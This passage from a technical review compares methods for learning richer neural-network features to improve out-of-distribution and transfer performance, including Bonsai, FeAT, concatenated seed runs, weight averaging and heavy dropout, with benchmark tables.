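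Zhang and colleagues replied with tests on Camelyon17, a tumour-image dataset. IRMv1, vREx and CLOvE each averaged 69.6% accuracy on frozen ERM features, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, compared with about 78% on frozen Bonsai features. They concluded that the ERM features were not rich enough.

But this doesn't quite answer the objection, because Rosenfeld and colleagues asked whether a good last layer exists for the ERM features, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested whether training can find one without data from the test hospital. On Camelyon17, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to the original, fitting the last layer on a random part of the pooled training and test images. ERM features reached 95.1% and Bonsai features 95.2%.

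This result supports Rosenfeld and colleagues. ERM features seem to contain nearly everything a linear classifier needs, at least once it has labels from the new hospital. Rich features would then help by making a good last layer easier to find from the training hospitals alone. That is still valuable, since labels from the new hospital are unavailable in this setting.

### An independent comparison

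Chen and colleagues also developed FeAT (feature augmented training), a competitor to Bonsai. Like Bonsai, it splits the examples into those classified correctly and those classified wrongly, but it keeps training one network instead of starting afresh. In each round, one term in the objective trains the network on the examples it got wrong, and another preserves its performance on those it got right.

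On Colored MNIST, FeAT behaves much as the reasoning about Bonsai predicts. After one round, the network scored 85.1% in training and 11.1% on the test, as a rule based on colour would. After two rounds, it scored 71.9% and 70.6%, close to the figures for a rule based on shape. A third round reduced test accuracy to 10.1%, so FeAT needs to stop before then. It can detect when to stop without test data, because the third round also sharply reduced accuracy on examples the network had previously classified correctly.

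Chen and colleagues confirmed Bonsai's benefit on this task. When trained on frozen features, IRMv1 reached 59.8% with ERM's, 70.3% with Bonsai's and 70.6% with FeAT's. Bonsai did less well on their six WILDS datasets. The table covers two of these, giving test accuracy for Camelyon17 and accuracy on the worst-scoring demographic group for CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic online comments.

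| Features from | Camelyon17, ERM | Camelyon17, IRMv1 | CivilComments, ERM | CivilComments, IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.3 | 75.7 | 55.5 | 68.8 |
| Bonsai | 74.0 | 73.6 | 63.3 | 68.4 |
| FeAT | 77.8 | 78.0 | 68.1 | 70.3 |

On Camelyon17, Bonsai did no better than ERM, which scored several points higher than in the 2022 experiments. Chen and colleagues gave each method the same number of training steps, apart from Bonsai's merging stage, and used a smaller step size and no weight decay. Their Bonsai result is close to the 74.7% that Zhang and colleagues got with trainable Bonsai features and settings chosen on the spare hospital. The large gain from 2022 may therefore depend on freezing the features and on the details of training. Bonsai was also slower, taking 215 minutes on Camelyon17, compared with 101 for FeAT and 56 for ERM.

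On CivilComments, IRMv1 adds 13 points with ERM features, 5 with Bonsai features and 2 with FeAT features. Better features and the penalty seem partly interchangeable here, since the penalty matters less as the features improve. This pattern does not appear on Colored MNIST, where ERM stays far below chance with both Bonsai and FeAT features.

### Camelyon17 in 2026

A network trained from scratch on images from the three hospitals still does poorly on images from other hospitals. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, it scored 96.6% on new images from the training hospitals, but 78.7% on one held-out hospital and 67.3% on the other.

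Features pre-trained on other images look much more robust. In *HypCBC*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2026) trained only a small classifier on top of frozen features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network.

They compared objectives on these features by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the classifier ranks a random tumour image above a random healthy one. On the test hospital, plain ERM scored 98.3%, invariant risk minimization 98.2% and vREx 98.4%. These scores are not comparable with the accuracies above, but they are so high that a penalty could improve them only slightly. On skin and retina images, where there was more room for improvement, invariant risk minimization scored about two to three points lower than ERM. The Camelyon17 result shows that a simple classifier on good features can rank images from a new hospital almost perfectly without any invariance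 penalty. It does not directly test Bonsai's approach, because DINOv2 differs from the 2022 networks in its architecture as well as its training data.

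## Tests on transfer: repeated training and fine-tuning

Most of Zhang and Bottou's experiments reuse a network on a new labeled task, so a new last layer can select the helpful features without an invariance penalty. These experiments can show whether extra features help, but they provide little evidence on whether penalties are useful without such labels.

### Training the same network several times

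For CAT*n*, Zhang and Bottou train one architecture *n* times with the same data, algorithm and settings. They change only the random seed, which determines the initial weights, the make-up of the batches and the random augmentations of the training images. They then concatenate the features of all *n* networks and train a linear probe on them for the new task.

Other researchers combine more varied networks. For example, *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) presents a method for combining features from several foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained for general use. A gain from combining such networks might come from the extra data or the different architectures. If only the random seed changes, each run could have found the same features as the others, so a gain suggests that a single run misses some useful features.

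The main experiment uses ResNet50, a standard image network, trained on the 1.2 million labelled photographs of ImageNet. The new tasks are iNaturalist (plant and animal species), CIFAR100 and CIFAR10. The table gives accuracies in percent, with linear probing on the three new tasks.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 23.5M | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 | 90.6 |
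| One network, twice as wide | 94M | 77.6 | 37.3 | 72.7 | 90.9 |
| One network, four times as wide | 375M | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 | 92.1 |
| Four ResNet50s, trained jointly | 94M | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 | 90.6 |
| CAT4 | 94M | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 | 93.1 |
| CAT10 | 235M | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 | 93.8 |

CAT10 and the widest network are nearly tied on ImageNet, but CAT10 leads by 11 points on iNaturalist. Because iNaturalist leaves more room for improvement, it is fairer to compare the share of one ResNet50's errors that each removes. CAT10 removes 11% on ImageNet and 19% on iNaturalist, while the widest network removes 12% and 1%.

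The number of features doesn't explain the difference either. The widest network and CAT4 both pass four times as many features to the last layer as one ResNet50, but CAT4 is 8 points better on iNaturalist. Joining copies also helps with a deeper network, ResNet152. Joining ten copies raises ImageNet accuracy from 77.9% to 80.2% and iNaturalist accuracy from 39.7% to 52.7%.

The jointly trained network is the closest control, since it has the same architecture as CAT4 and differs only in that its four parts are trained together. Zhang and Bottou fitted a separate linear classifier to each part and measured its accuracy on the ImageNet training images. One part reached 74.3% and the others 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%, as expected from gradient starvation. The joint network still beats a single ResNet50 by 4 points on iNaturalist without being any better on ImageNet, so the weak parts may contain something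 useful.

### Pre-training without labels

Self-supervised methods learn from unlabelled images, typically by making the features of two altered copies of one picture similar. They must also stop the network from giving every picture the same features. Zhang and Bottou note that this requirement tends to fill the representation with useful features, so one might expect a single run to leave out fewer of them.

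The results fit that expectation. With SwAV, one such method, a single ResNet50 already reaches 42.4% on iNaturalist, and five joined copies reach 49.1%. A single wide network with five times as many parameters as the joined copies comes close, at 48.1%. Among networks pre-trained on a billion Instagram images, three joined networks scored 47.2% on iNaturalist, and a single network of roughly the same total size scored 46.9%. But the three networks differed in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

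One experiment goes against the claim. Zhang and Bottou pre-trained small networks on CIFAR10 with SimSiam, another self-supervised method, and tested them on CIFAR100 by linear probing. Four networks trained jointly reached 64.4%, compared with 63.1% for four trained separately (CAT4). The joint network also scored higher with only a tenth of the CIFAR100 training data (49.7% against 47.5%), although it was slightly worse on CIFAR10. With two networks, separate training scored much higher, 59.4% against 55.7%. The paper gives no variation between runs for these figures, and its discussion compares CAT*n* only with wide networks. Still, under some objectives, a single run can apparently collect as many useful features as several.

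Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, behaved more like the ResNets. Two of them joined together outperformed the individual networks on ImageNet, with linear probing and after fine-tuning. A still larger transformer scored about 1% lower than the joined pair after fine-tuning.

### The ensembling objection

CAT10 takes ten times as much compute to train and run as one ResNet50. That is less than the widest network takes, if parameter count is a fair guide, and CAT4 does far better on iNaturalist than a single network of its size. A more serious objection is that this is just ordinary ensembling, which averages the predictions of several networks, and that a better single network would do as well.

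Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, give good evidence for this view. They collected 137 networks trained on CIFAR10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, and compared each network's accuracy on the original test images with its accuracy on shifted ones, such as new photographs of the same classes. A single network's accuracy on the original images predicts its accuracy on the shifted ones quite well. Ensembles of four networks followed the same trend, even when the four had different architectures. When an ensemble of four small networks had the same error on CIFAR10 as one wider network, the two also had the same error on a shifted version, and they mostly improved on the same images. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensembles are more robust only to the extent that they are more accurate on the original test images.

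CAT10 and the widest ResNet perform clearly differently on iNaturalist, so CAT*n* does not follow that rule. This is probably because Abe and colleagues kept the classes and the last layers fixed, whereas Zhang and Bottou changed the classes and fitted a new last layer. Unlike an average of fixed predictions, a new last layer can give more weight to a feature that was redundant on ImageNet but matters for telling two beetles apart.

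The objection is stronger for the Camelyon17 tumour images, where the classes stay the same and the last layer is never trained on labels from the test hospital. On these images, Zhang and Bottou compared CAT*n* with a single network of ordinary size, but not with a larger one of equal in-distribution accuracy.

### Two-stage fine-tuning

Developers often prefer fine-tuning to linear probing because it usually gives better accuracy, but with fine-tuning the advantage of CAT*n* almost disappears at first. The table gives accuracies in percent after fine-tuning on each task.

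| Network | Method | iNaturalist | CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | Plain fine-tuning | 64.2 | 85.6 | 97.5 |
| One network, four times as wide | Plain fine-tuning | 67.0 | 88.0 | 97.9 |
| Five networks distilled into one | Plain fine-tuning | 64.2 | 85.3 | 97.1 |
| CAT10 | Plain fine-tuning | 64.4 | 86.7 | 97.2 |
| CAT10 | Two-stage fine-tuning | 69.1 | 88.5 | 98.2 |

In plain fine-tuning, all ten networks train together on the new task. Zhang and Bottou suspect that this single run makes the features less rich, just as a single pre-training run does. Their two-stage method first fine-tunes each network separately, then freezes and joins the features and trains a new last layer on them. This adds almost 5 points on iNaturalist.

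They admit that the result is puzzling, because fine-tuning each network separately should impoverish its features too. Their explanation is again that one part takes over when all of them train together. The iNaturalist test images also come from the same distribution as the images used for fine-tuning, so joining networks would bring no gain if training were ideal. The 5-point gain therefore also reflects how far real fine-tuning is from the ideal. Averaging the predictions of the separately fine-tuned networks does almost as well, which makes this result look much more like ordinary ensembling than the linear-probing result does.

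Distilling many networks into one avoids having to run them all, but after fine-tuning, the distilled network is no better than an ordinary ResNet50. It keeps some of the benefit when its features stay frozen. In the SimSiam experiment, five networks distilled into one scored 60.8% on CIFAR100, compared with 55.3% for a single network and 63.7% for CAT5.

### Model Ratatouille

Ramé and colleagues get one network of ordinary size in a different way, by averaging weights:

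1. Take one pre-trained network and fine-tune a copy on each of several auxiliary tasks. Keep one copy as it is.
2. Give every copy the same last layer, found by linear probing the original network on the target task.
3. Fine-tune each copy on the target task.
4. Average the weights of all the copies.

It isn't obvious that the last step should work, since a network's output is not linear in its weights and the average of two good networks can be useless. The method relies on a property called linear mode connectivity. For two sets of weights $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it requires roughly that

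$$\text{acc}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_a+\lambda\theta_b\big)\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,\text{acc}(\theta_a)+\lambda\,\text{acc}(\theta_b).$$

A network made by averaging the weights of two networks must be at least as accurate as the average of their accuracies, taken in the same proportions. Earlier researchers had found that this holds for networks fine-tuned on one task from the same pre-trained weights. Model soups, the main competing method, use this property to average several such networks without auxiliary tasks. Ramé and colleagues proposed that the property often still holds when the networks are first fine-tuned on different auxiliary tasks.

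They tested this on five DomainBed datasets, using the other four as auxiliary tasks for each target and averaging 20 networks. The table gives the average out-of-distribution accuracy in percent.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, best of 20 runs | 65.6 |
| Auxiliary task first, best of 20 runs | 65.6 |
| Auxiliary weights averaged before target fine-tuning | 65.8 |
| Predictions of 20 plain runs averaged | 67.2 |
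| Model soups | 67.6 |
| Model Ratatouille | 68.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from averaging, and the auxiliary tasks add half a point. When both methods average 60 networks instead of 20, the difference shrinks to 0.3 points. The auxiliary tasks seem to help by making the networks more varied. In one test on household objects, averages were best when about half the networks had gone through an auxiliary task. But these tasks also add new data, so the result doesn't show what a single run on fixed data leaves out.

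Averaging failed for both wildlife photographs (TerraIncognita) and tumour images when one of the two auxiliary tasks was RxRx, a medical image dataset. RxRx could still help with household objects. Ramé and colleagues argue that either the auxiliary task or the target has to resemble the pre-training data. Averaging also failed for one environment of another dataset, VLCS.

Selecting which networks to average can also reduce accuracy. A greedy procedure that adds networks according to their in-distribution accuracy scored 49.2% on TerraIncognita, while averaging all the networks scored 51.8%. The greedy procedure kept only a few networks and so lost much of the variety in the full set.

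### Fine-tuning with very large dropout

In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou gave up the idea that several networks are needed, at least for fine-tuning. They used dropout, an old technique that sets randomly chosen features to zero during training. They applied it to the last representation at a rate of 90%, far higher than usual, and multiplied the remaining features by ten to keep the average output unchanged.

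The earlier two-feature example, in which both features equal the label in training, shows why this might work. With dropout rate $\lambda$ and weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the expected training loss is

$$(w_1+w_2-1)^2+\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

At $\lambda=0.9$ the fraction equals 9, so weights (1, 0) give a loss of 9 and weights (½, ½) give 4.5. Without dropout, both would give zero. With dropout, the loss is therefore lower when the last layer's weight is spread over redundant features.

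The next table gives average out-of-distribution accuracy (%) on four DomainBed datasets for a ResNet50 and a large vision transformer. These figures are not comparable with those for Model Ratatouille because they come from fewer datasets and a different pre-trained ResNet50.

| Method | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.0 | 70.5 |
| Ensemble of snapshots from one run | 72.9 | 70.5 |
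| Ensemble of several runs | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| Average of weights from one run | 72.9 | 70.6 |
| 90% dropout | 74.0 | 71.4 |

The exact dropout rate isn't critical. For the ResNet50, the average score is 73.3% at a rate of 50% and 73.5% at 95%. Ensembling networks fine-tuned with dropout raises the score only to 74.6%, so dropout seems to provide most of the benefit of ensembling here.

Heavy dropout fails when a network is trained from scratch. On VLCS, the best dropout rate was then close to zero, and rates above 50% hurt accuracy both in and out of distribution. Zhang and Bottou explain that fine-tuning mostly reuses features already in the network, while heavy dropout makes it hard to create new ones. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, similarly found that language models trained in one pass over their data did better on later tasks,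 such as question answering, when they were trained without dropout.

If this explanation is right, dropout should help more when pre-training has produced richer features. Zhang and Bottou compared two ResNet50s pre-trained on the same ImageNet photographs, one with simple image alterations and the other with a much wider range. Dropout raised the first network's accuracy from 70.0% to 70.6% and the second's from 72.0% to 74.0%. This matches their prediction, though they assumed that the second network had richer features and did not measure them. Better pre-training alone added 2 points, more than three times what dropout added to the weaker network.

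### The 2025 thesis and tests on language models

In *AI for the Open-World*, Zhang makes rich features one of three principles for machines that must learn many new tasks from few examples. The other two are disentangled representations, which should reduce the number of examples needed, and learning during use. The thesis compares rich features to a large toolbox, disentangled representations to an organized one, and learning during use to a skilled hand. The evidence for rich features comes mainly from the image experiments in the earlier papers.

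Two studies from 2026 test related ideas on language models. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on web text, then on a specialized subject such as music, and finally on something else, such as chemistry. Mixing some of the music data into the first stage barely changed how well a model handled music after the second stage, but the model forgot less about music in the third. Dropout in the second stage also reduced later forgetting. So two models can perform equally well on the task they were trained for and still differ in ways that affect later training, much like CAT10 and the wide network trained on ImageNet.

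Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, come closer to the original question. They trained 278 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. The training text stated relations between cities, such as distances, without giving their coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to work out angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on sets that mixed the two. The models' pre-training losses were all within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed sets ranged from 7% to 50%.

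Yang and Park also improved a poor model by training it to match a good model's internal features, which raised accuracy from about 7% to 28%. Matching the good model's outputs did not help. This may explain why Zhang and Bottou's distilled network, which also learned from outputs, gained nothing after fine-tuning. The feature matching had to continue during fine-tuning, which fits their suspicion that fine-tuning damages good features.

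Matching features also worked in Pythia, a family of public language models. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy on questions that combine two separately learned facts rose from 22% to 40%, and the 410-million-parameter model improved too. Yang and Park don't know whether this holds for much larger models. They also show that some seeds lead to better features than others, but they don't show that each run misses features the others have. Testing that would require joining the features of separately trained language models, which neither they nor Feng and colleagues tried.
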